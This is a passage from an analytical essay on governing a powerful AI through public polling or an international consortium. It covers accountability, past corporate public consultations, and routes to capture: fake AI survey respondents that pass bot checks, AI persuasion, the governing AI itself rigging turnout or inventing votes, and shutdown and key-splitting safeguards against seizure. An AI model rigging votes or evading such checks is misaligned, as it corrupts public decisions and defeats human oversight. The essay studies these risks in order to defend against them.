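Even when a chain of accountability works, decision-makers may answer to the wrong people. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability to the people a decision affects from accountability to those who granted the power. Voters in a national election are both, but in an international body the two groups can be quite different. Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist, had to resign after he antagonised the US government, one of the Bank's main funders. The poor people the Bank wrote about empowering had no comparable power over its staff.

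The same could happen in the valley. If its government accepted the October date in return for cheap electricity, its delegate did what his government wanted. He answers to that government, not to the people in the tents. Those people might do better by finding allies abroad. In the 1980s, environmental campaigners opposed World Bank loans for dams by working through the politics of the bank's member states.

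Grant and Keohane rate the constraints on multilateral organisations as strong, but think powerful states are limited more by the need to bargain than by accountability. A consortium could therefore answer to its strongest member without making that member accountable to anyone abroad. If one state held more than half the votes, as in the Intelsat for AGI plan, the others could question its delegate but couldn't outvote that state on ordinary decisions.

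### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The power to dismiss someone is of limited use if the dismissal doesn't last. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026)). According to OpenAI, the four remaining directors were its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

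By the end of 20 November, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever also signed the letter (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). Noam Brown, a researcher, wrote that unless Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, came back, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Altman returned as chief executive four days after his removal, and McCauley resigned.

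The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety. The directors had acted without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and they hadn't expected to destabilise the company. In Bovens's terms, they imposed consequences without first holding the debate, so they had little to show the employees when the revolt began.

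The directors also depended on Altman for much of what they knew. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In his own testimony, Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said there had been misunderstandings (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, not whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

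The board had the legal power to decide, but whether or not it was right about Altman, it couldn't make its decision hold against employees who had no formal authority over it. One could still see the revolt as accountability working, since employees stopped four people from wrecking the company. Mira Murati, briefly interim chief executive, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman hadn't returned (the Chinese news site Phoenix relayed her remarks from Bloomberg).

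Delegates could be in the same position if hospitals and power grids depended on the AI. They might vote to switch it off or replace the company that ran it, then reverse the decision as blackouts spread. Voters in the polling design could do the same. A trained second operator and working backup systems would make the threat of dismissal more credible. The comparison with OpenAI isn't exact, because its employees could move to a competitor, while staff at a consortium with a monopoly might have nowhere similar to go. A large member state could still threaten to leave.

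### Domination and the power to contest

Accountability deals with what people in power have done, but Philip Pettit, the philosopher who named the discursive dilemma, is also concerned with what they could do. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. On this view, living under such a power is domination even if its holder never uses it.

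Suppose voters keep rejecting the dam. The valley's inhabitants still know that voters could approve it next month, which would flood their homes. They may put off mending their roofs, or avoid annoying people in the cities. Other voters have treated them well so far, but could stop whenever they liked.

Pettit thinks a state can coerce people without dominating them if they have "equally shared control" over those in power and can effectively contest their decisions. The polling design shares control more equally than a consortium in which rich states have more votes, but it is bad at letting people contest decisions. A farmer who objects to the dam needs to know why it is going ahead, put her case to someone other than the people who outvoted her, and have construction paused while they consider it. The polling design offers her only another vote by the same electorate.

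In the consortium design, her government can demand reasons, propose a delay or use whatever court the charter provides. But if her government supports the dam, she has no more power to contest it than under the polling design. A charter could let individuals complain directly to an independent body that can suspend a project. Without a provision like this, neither design protects her from domination.

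### When the AI knows more than its overseers

Rost asks what would happen if an AI far more capable than any human institution held a limited governing role. Humans could override it, and its authority would expire unless they renewed it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job and tests the arrangement against six requirements. The last column of the table applies the same requirements to an AI that only carries out what voters or delegates decide.

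| Requirement | Rost's finding for a governing AI | An AI that only executes |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can understand and accept the reasons for its decisions | Fails; needs new political theory | A problem only for choices the AI makes itself |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face consequences | Depends on technical progress | Humans answer, but may rely on the AI's explanations |
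| Corrigibility: humans can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress | The same problem |
| Non-domination: people can contest its decisions | Fails; needs new political theory | People mostly need to contest human decisions |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government can't | Fails; better design might help | The same risk that its role will grow |
| Resilience: society can cope if it breaks down | Fails; better design might help | The same problem |

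Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI might solve the first problem but not the second. One objection is that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail a test built on democratic theory. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet its standard for accountability.

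A central bank also helps illustrate, by contrast, Rost's argument that separate checks can weaken together. Its reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its head, see whether inflation is on target, and appoint someone else, so one weak check doesn't ruin the others. With a vastly more capable AI, explanations, questions and sanctions all depend on overseers being able to evaluate its work independently. If they can't, all three checks weaken at once, along with the public's ability to understand and contest the AI's decisions.

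Suppose a parliament, a court and a newspaper each miss a serious error one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same AI to explain the evidence, that could rise to one time in ten.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to the decision to build the dam. Cheap electricity is a reason anyone can understand, and humans acted on it. But if the AI had forecast that the houses would be ready, the delegates could say they had relied on the forecast, and perhaps nobody could tell whether that was reasonable.

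Rost discusses a similar problem in American courts. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit more crimes, even though its developer kept the method secret. Judges could consider the score but not let it determine the sentence. That limit works if the judge can form an independent view. If delegates can't assess the AI's advice, the AI may in practice make the decisions even though the delegates cast every vote.

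The answer depends on what the AI is advising about. Anyone can visit the building site and see whether the houses have roofs, but a forecast of the dam's effect on the region's economy over 50 years is much harder to check. Rost suggests limiting a governing AI to areas where people can judge it by results. For an AI that only executes decisions, a charter could require evidence that people can check themselves before it does anything irreversible.

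The AI's role may also grow. Rost expects legislatures to hand over more decisions when an AI performs well, emergencies to push it beyond its mandate, and the mandate's limits to be unclear. After a winter like this one, the delegates might tell the AI to choose the next filling date, and voters, who have less time to spare, might do so sooner. The AI would probably choose better than they did, but if it chose badly, the survivors could only ask why anyone had let it choose, because no voter or delegate would have picked the date.

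## What happened when technology companies asked the public?

Nobody has put a powerful AI under either design, but technology companies have held votes and surveys on how their products should behave. Facebook went furthest by promising to follow the result if enough users voted.

### Facebook's votes

In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to the documents that governed the site, including its rules on personal data. The result was binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part, and advisory otherwise. Facebook held three of these votes.

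| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.3% | About 75% for the new documents | Waived the threshold and adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old documents | Treated the result as advice and ended the votes |

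The first vote drew about a hundredth of the turnout the rule required (the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, 2009). Facebook accepted the result anyway, and its general counsel said it would consider lowering the threshold (ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*). Some researchers had already called the vote "democracy theatre", a way to head off criticism without giving up control (ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*).

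The threshold was still 30 per cent in June 2012. In a statement included in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Facebook said it would adopt its new documents because too few people had voted to stop it.

The December vote was partly on Facebook's proposal to end users' power to approve or reject policy changes, as *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reported. Facebook also wanted to share personal data with companies it owned, such as Instagram. HumanIPO gave the final count as 589,141 against the changes and 79,731 in favour. For the result to be binding, about 300 million users had to vote, roughly 450 times as many as took part.

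Under this rule, not voting helped Facebook, because it could do as it liked if turnout fell short. Users who supported its changes had no reason to vote, since voting would only have brought their opponents closer to the threshold. Facebook also waived the threshold when voters agreed with it and enforced it both times they didn't. A charter for either design should say what happens if turnout falls short, and shouldn't let the side that benefits decide whether to waive the threshold.

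Facebook did have a point, though, because the people who voted no in December were less than 0.06 per cent of its billion users, and they had selected themselves. Users who worried about privacy were probably more likely to vote, so the 88 per cent is weak evidence of what everyone else wanted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet (eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*). But without a threshold, a tiny group could have set the rules for a billion people.

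The polling design would face the same choice, because even if it asked everyone, some people wouldn't answer. Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the last vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. An AI that polled people daily might get even fewer replies per poll.

Low turnout could help the valley. Suppose all 40,000 of its inhabitants voted against the dam, and turnout elsewhere in the five countries matched Facebook's 0.07 per cent. About 70,000 outsiders would vote, and the valley would win if slightly more than 15,000 of them took its side, although under Facebook's rule the result wouldn't have counted. Voluntary voting roughly reflects how strongly people feel, since those with more at stake are more likely to vote. But low turnout would also help any other small, determined group, including one that wanted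 to harm the valley.

### Anthropic's public constitution

A company can avoid the turnout problem by surveying a representative sample. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot tests without this filter had produced too many junk answers.

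Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, an AI compares pairs of possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the model learns to give answers like the ones picked. The researchers produced a public version of the constitution as follows:

1. They wrote 21 statements to start with, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.
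2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the statements. After 30 votes they could add their own for others to vote on. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
5. The researchers gave each statement a score for agreement across both groups and kept the highest-scoring ones.
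6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the AI.

A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Suppose one group has 70 people and the other has 30. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, 69 of the 100 people support it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. Since neither share can be more than 1, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group agreed with it.

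The process wasn't simple majority rule, though the legal researcher Caputo (2026) criticises it in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* as "a kind of rule by the majority" and writes that the majority won on divisive statements. One of Caputo's examples is the statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, on which the two groups strongly disagreed. A majority of participants may well have been on one side, but a statement that most of either group rejected couldn't enter the constitution, however many votes it had overall.

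Caputo is right that the chosen principles would govern the model for everyone, including people who voted against them. Two groups are also too few to protect a small minority. Suppose members of one religion make up a sixth of a group, and all of them reject a statement. If everyone else in their group and 95 per cent of the other group agree with it, the statement scores 0.79 and passes easily.

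The method can also only block principles, much like a supermajority rule. It kept out a principle telling the AI not to prioritise marginalised communities, but it also kept out the one telling it to do so. Where a constitution doesn't address an issue, the model's behaviour depends on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

A random sample can completely miss a group as small as the valley's population. A sample of 1,000 people measures a majority's support to within about 3 percentage points, even in a population of billions. But a random sample of 1,000 people from the river countries would have a 67 per cent chance of including nobody from the valley. The poll's designer could deliberately include some of the valley's inhabitants, but would have to know in advance that they were the ones at risk.

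Participants agreed with each other to a surprising extent. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation might rise above partisan divisions. But the wording probably explains much of this agreement. Under one principle, the AI should choose the response with "the most good qualities", which few people would be likely to oppose. Everyone in the river countries could agree that the AI should contribute to the good of humans and still disagree about the dam. Huang and colleagues accept that people may share a principle but differ over how to apply it, and they left the model to deal with conflicts between principles.

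About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. To compare the two, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

- The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.
- The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, race and religion.
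- Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They judged Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.
- Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, and the other model declined to answer.

Public input didn't make the model noticeably worse, which is evidence against the worry that ordinary people can't write workable rules for an AI. However, the researchers couldn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. Caputo notes that Claude still had its original constitution, rather than the public's, when the press reported on the experiment in October 2023.

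### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

Participants didn't have to read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time.

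That figure is hard to interpret because it compares people with one model's reading of the Model Spec, which leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI points out that the model had also learned from human preferences earlier in its training. That training may partly explain why it agreed with participants, whatever the Model Spec said.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a model both looked for changes that would bring the document closer to participants' views, and internal reviewers decided which to make. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the exercise, gives three of the results.

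| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the AI may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, pending work on safeguards |

The adopted change mostly clarified an existing OpenAI rule. The company also warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules, so the public had less influence over those than over the others.

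In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all, and Sam Altman defended the decision against heavy criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). A large share of participants had wanted this, but that doesn't show the survey caused the decision. The company did not loosen its position on political content, and a copy of its campaign rules from June 2026 still bans messages tailored to individual voters or groups of voters.

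The refusal on political messages seems reasonable. Participants judged one answer at a time, and one persuasive letter to a voter may look harmless. Nobody asked them to consider a campaign that sent a different letter to each of 50 million voters. The polling design could have the same problem whenever people vote on single cases and the AI then applies their answer millions of times.

But the company could also have refused for a bad reason. Participants had no way to appeal, and OpenAI didn't check with them that its proposals matched what they had meant. It also focused on preferences that were common across the whole group and left disagreements among participants for later research. That is a sensible place to start, but it would postpone the views of a persistent minority. OpenAI says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

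### Statements and summaries written by AI

Participants in these exercises voted or ranked answers without talking to each other. Discussion is harder to organise for large numbers of people. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) say that citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. They think AI could help many more people deliberate by summarising what participants say and finding points of agreement.

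The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

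More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together during the process. The researchers also analysed the text and found that successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position.

This is encouraging, but including a point in a statement isn't the same as acting on it. "We recognise that families in the valley will lose their homes, but the region needs the electricity" mentions the dissenters but still supports flooding the valley. The groups also had only about five members, so a single dissenter was a fifth of the group, while only one person in 2,500 lives in the valley.

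With more participants, small groups may drop out of the text altogether. Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often under-represent minority views, citing Zhu and colleagues (2025) among others. Minority views are also scarcer in models' training text. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that developers often discard training examples on which human raters disagree, which teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

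Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting values, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the responses handled the difficulty well by their standard. Some gave the mainstream view as though the groups agreed. The researchers built the prompts to expose such failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

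Even a perfectly proportional summary could leave out the people with the most to lose. If everyone in the river countries wrote to the AI about the dam and it condensed their letters into 1,000 words, the valley's share would be less than half a word. The AI would have to give more space to people with more at stake, and somebody would have to tell it to. Delegates in a consortium would need the same safeguard if they relied on AI summaries to learn what the public thought, though they could at least ask to read the valley's letters.

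### What the companies didn't ask

Most of these questions were about how a chatbot should talk, so a participant who disliked the result lost very little. The Moral Machine survey asked about life and death, but nobody's life depended on the answers. People might behave quite differently in a poll where they could lose their homes, or save money at someone else's expense.

The companies also decided which subjects to raise. Huang and colleagues write that their process didn't cover how an AI company is organised or governed, and warn against assuming it is suitable for that. Participants could ask for a more objective chatbot, but not for the company to slow down or change owners. Facebook did hold a vote on a question about its own power, but set a turnout threshold of more than twice the number of people who voted in that year's American presidential election.

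## How could each design be captured or break down?

Nobody had much reason to cheat in the companies' consultations, because the results would only change a chatbot slightly. People would have a stronger reason to rig a vote on who gets electricity or medicine. The official who writes the ballot might do it, as might a foreign government or the strongest member of a consortium. The AI might also do it, if it doesn't follow its instructions as faithfully as everyone hoped.

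### Rigging the question

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to change an AI's behavior by changing its estimate of society's values. The AI's designer must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and can cheat in each decision. For example, a loaded poll question such as "Should the AI prevent blackouts by finishing the dam?" distorts the measurement, though opponents would notice one this crude.

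Baum also describes a subtler method. There are usually several defensible ways to run a vote, so a designer could work out which one gives the result she wants, then offer a respectable reason for choosing it. An AI that can forecast votes could do this for every poll. Auditors could give a small random group a different wording and compare the answers, which would show whether the wording mattered but not why someone chose it.

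Letting the public propose questions creates another weakness. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that AI makes citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft the law, organise the campaign and tailor the arguments. He fears "plebiscitarian instability". Suppose the dam's backers can force a vote every month and need to win only once, while the valley has a 90 per cent chance of winning each vote. If the votes are independent, the dam has a 72 per cent chance of passing within a year.

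### Who turns up

Uneven turnout can reverse a result without any false votes. If 60 per cent of people oppose the dam but only 15 per cent of them vote, while 30 per cent of its supporters do, the dam wins by 12 per cent of the population to 9. Baum's examples of how to cause this include demoralising advertisements and telling opponents the wrong day for the vote. An AI that sends out the ballots could do it by reminding some people more often than others.

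AI also seems to be good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The kinds of conversation that changed the most minds weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. A campaign could therefore win a poll by mobilizing its existing supporters, without changing anyone's mind.

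Officials can publish turnout by region and rerun a suspicious vote, so this failure is fairly easy to see and correct, as long as the AI waits before acting.

### Fake voters

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI program that answers online surveys. It takes on an age, income and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. In 6,000 trials of the questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless respondents, it passed 99.8 per cent of the time. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct it to shift the result of a poll.

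Researchers disagree about how often this happens. A study funded by the survey company Prolific found that fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16 per cent. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check Prolific's detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, replied that Westwood had overstated the danger.

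In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests for AI agents on 211 people in person, and 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five best tests. On seven survey platforms, between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents failed. Prolific had the lowest rate, which was not clearly different from the rate among the people tested in person. Some of the respondents who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text, so these figures don't measure AI use exactly.

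Independent experts also built AI agents to beat the tests. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey failed every time. One whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That would deter someone taking surveys for the money, but not necessarily someone trying to get a dam approved. If the dam lost by 51% to 49% in a poll of 100 million people, slightly more than 2 million fake votes would reverse the result. At $6.23 each, they would cost about $12.5 million, which is small compared with the price of a dam.

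Cheaper AI agents might be enough to fake votes in a majority poll. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, including three that anyone can download and run for the cost of the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check. Their free-text answers gave them away most clearly, but a yes-or-no ballot would have no such answers to check.

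Registration is therefore the main obstacle for an attacker. If an official has to check each voter's identity in person, the attacker must steal or forge 2 million identities. An AI that counts the votes could invent them without using any identities, so someone else needs to be able to repeat the count. Once fake votes are mixed with real ones in a secret ballot, nobody can separate them, and the only remedy is a new vote.

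Identity checks also don't stop real voters from letting an AI answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. If many voters asked the AI that runs the poll how to vote, the results would largely reflect the AI's answers instead of the voters' own views.

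### Persuading the voters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a study in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes.

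The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. In a follow-up with one model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Packing it with factual claims helped much more, but in the most persuasive settings about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

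*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. The dam is more like the ballot measure, since most people don't have years of loyalty to one side.

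AI can also persuade people more effectively than ordinary campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. A short campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3.

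In all these experiments, people were paid to sit through the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

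| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (could be zero) | 21 |

The quiet chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it come up. People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

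This is good evidence that a company can't easily change an election by slipping political messages into answers about recipes and holiday plans. But the polling design removes the obstacle that Velez and colleagues found. The AI contacts everybody about a political question, and many people will ask it to explain the question before they vote. The kind of open conversation that moved support by 21 points could then happen before every poll. If one system ran everything, people who suspected bias would also have no other AI to switch to.

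The effect would probably be smaller if voters also heard the other side, since each of these chatbots argued for only one. A charter could have the AI show everyone the same published explanation instead of chatting with them. That would only partly help, because in the *Science* study, reading a fixed 200-word message from one of the models still moved opinion by about 7 points. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. Even if opinions drift back after a month, the AI may already have acted on the vote in a way that can't be undone, such as by flooding a valley.

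### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

Because the AI can't hold a poll on every decision, its operators will be tempted to let it predict the answers. There is some evidence that it could. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* (2025) cites a study in which language models reproduced people's survey answers about as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

Other results are less encouraging. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) describes earlier work that compared models' opinions with those of 60 American demographic groups and found a poor match. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only a little, perhaps because traits such as age and income don't determine what people think. According to *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), models' answers can also vary less than people's.

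When predicted votes miss the variety in people's views, small groups are affected most. A farmer in the valley may have the same age and occupation as farmers elsewhere in the five countries, most of whom would welcome cheaper electricity. An AI that predicted her vote from those two facts would probably record a yes, even if she would vote no. The national total would still be almost exactly right, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error.

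Random audits could catch larger errors. The AI would commit to its predictions in advance, and officials would then hold real polls on a few randomly chosen questions. If they audited 5 per cent of questions and the AI had falsified ten, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of testing at least one of the ten.

### Changing who the voters are

An AI that follows the values of everyone alive gives people a reason to change who is alive. Baum imagines two countries, one spending its money on AI and the other on weapons. The first builds a powerful AI and generously tells it to follow the values of all living humans. The second kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder makes this unlikely in most cases, but worries that states would be tempted to try it if the AI were powerful enough.

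Past killings already affect whom a poll of everyone alive would count, because the descendants the victims would have had were never born. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would be far more numerous today without the genocides they suffered, and that they tend to place more value on nature and future generations.

A government could also force a minority to assimilate, encourage its own supporters to have more children or, if AI systems could vote, make millions of copies of them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a similar risk in international projects. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by multiplying its digital or biological citizens. Forethought therefore recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes. Fixed shares would remove this incentive, but they would become steadily less fair as populations changed.

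Baum argues that no vote can settle which of these manipulations are wrong, because the manipulation changes the result of the vote. Designers need another ethical standard, or a mixture in which the AI follows society's values only within limits. They would have to choose those limits themselves, which brings back the problem of trusting the designers.

### Seizure by the strongest member

A consortium is harder to flood with fake voters, but the government of the country where its computers are located could seize them. In the Intelsat for AGI plan, half the computers would be in the United States. Forethought worries that the American government might take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI.

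The likelihood of capture depends partly on how much there is to gain. Forethought thinks that if AGI quickly led to something far more capable, its owner might be able to build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It calls this speculative. If it happened, the other members would be unable to respond, so any safeguard has to work before then.

Forethought proposes two. The first is a set of shutdown switches for the data centres, which the leaders of all nine founding countries could use. A switch would stop a takeover only if several things were true:

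- The other founders find out in time.
- The country that hosts the computers can't disconnect the switch.
- No working copy of the AI exists elsewhere.
- The founders are willing to shut down an AI that their own hospitals and power grids may depend on.

The number of founders who must agree to a shutdown also matters. If any one of them could use the switch alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or as blackmail, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 9 per cent per year. Requiring six of the nine to agree would nearly eliminate that risk, but the United States and three allies could then block a justified shutdown.

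As a second safeguard, Forethought would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. One way to do this is to hide the key in a mathematical curve and give each founder one point on it. Any six founders could then combine their points to reconstruct the curve, but five could learn nothing about the key.

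This protects stored weights well. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the host country could try to copy them while the AI was working. The safeguard therefore depends on chips that protect the weights even from whoever physically holds the chips. It also depends on the company that trained the model not having kept a copy. Forethought's condition, "if technically feasible", matters here. Even if the safeguard works, the AI could stay locked after a shutdown if any four founders refused to unlock it or lost their parts of the key.

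Neither safeguard restrains a member that controls the AI legally, as the United States would for ordinary decisions.

### Deadlock, secrecy and bribery

Forethought prefers its plan to a project led by the United Nations partly because the Security Council could deadlock. But its plan could stall too. Suppose only the founders have votes, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a major proposal. It would need votes from six founders, including the United States, so it would pass only about 56 per cent of the time.

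If the consortium's members deadlock, the outcome depends on what the AI does without a new instruction. If it keeps following the last one, the members who like that instruction have a reason to prolong the dispute. If it stops, whoever can best manage without it has the advantage. Deadlock is easy to see and ends as soon as the members agree, but people who needed a decision in the meantime may not recover.

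Secrecy is harder to deal with because it protects the consortium from theft as well as from criticism. Forethought wants very strong security so that outsiders can't steal the model, and notes that security gets harder as more countries take part. Every inspector is another person who might leak the weights, but with too few inspectors, the host country could copy the model or a delegate could take a bribe undetected.

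If the five river states are split three to two, a briber can change the result by bribing one delegate in the majority, whereas a fraudster in the close poll needed 2 million votes. Publishing each delegate's vote helps citizens hold their governments to account, but it also lets a briber check that the delegate voted as agreed. If governments discover the bribe before the AI has acted, they can dismiss the corrupt delegate and vote again.

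### Relying on the AI's advice

The consortium could be captured without bribery if its delegates believed whatever the AI told them. Velez and colleagues found that persuasion is weak in ordinary use because the relevant subject rarely comes up, but delegates would discuss the consortium's business with the AI all day. They might be harder to persuade than the public, since people who follow politics closely tend to have firmer views, but that wouldn't help much on technical questions on which they had no prior view.

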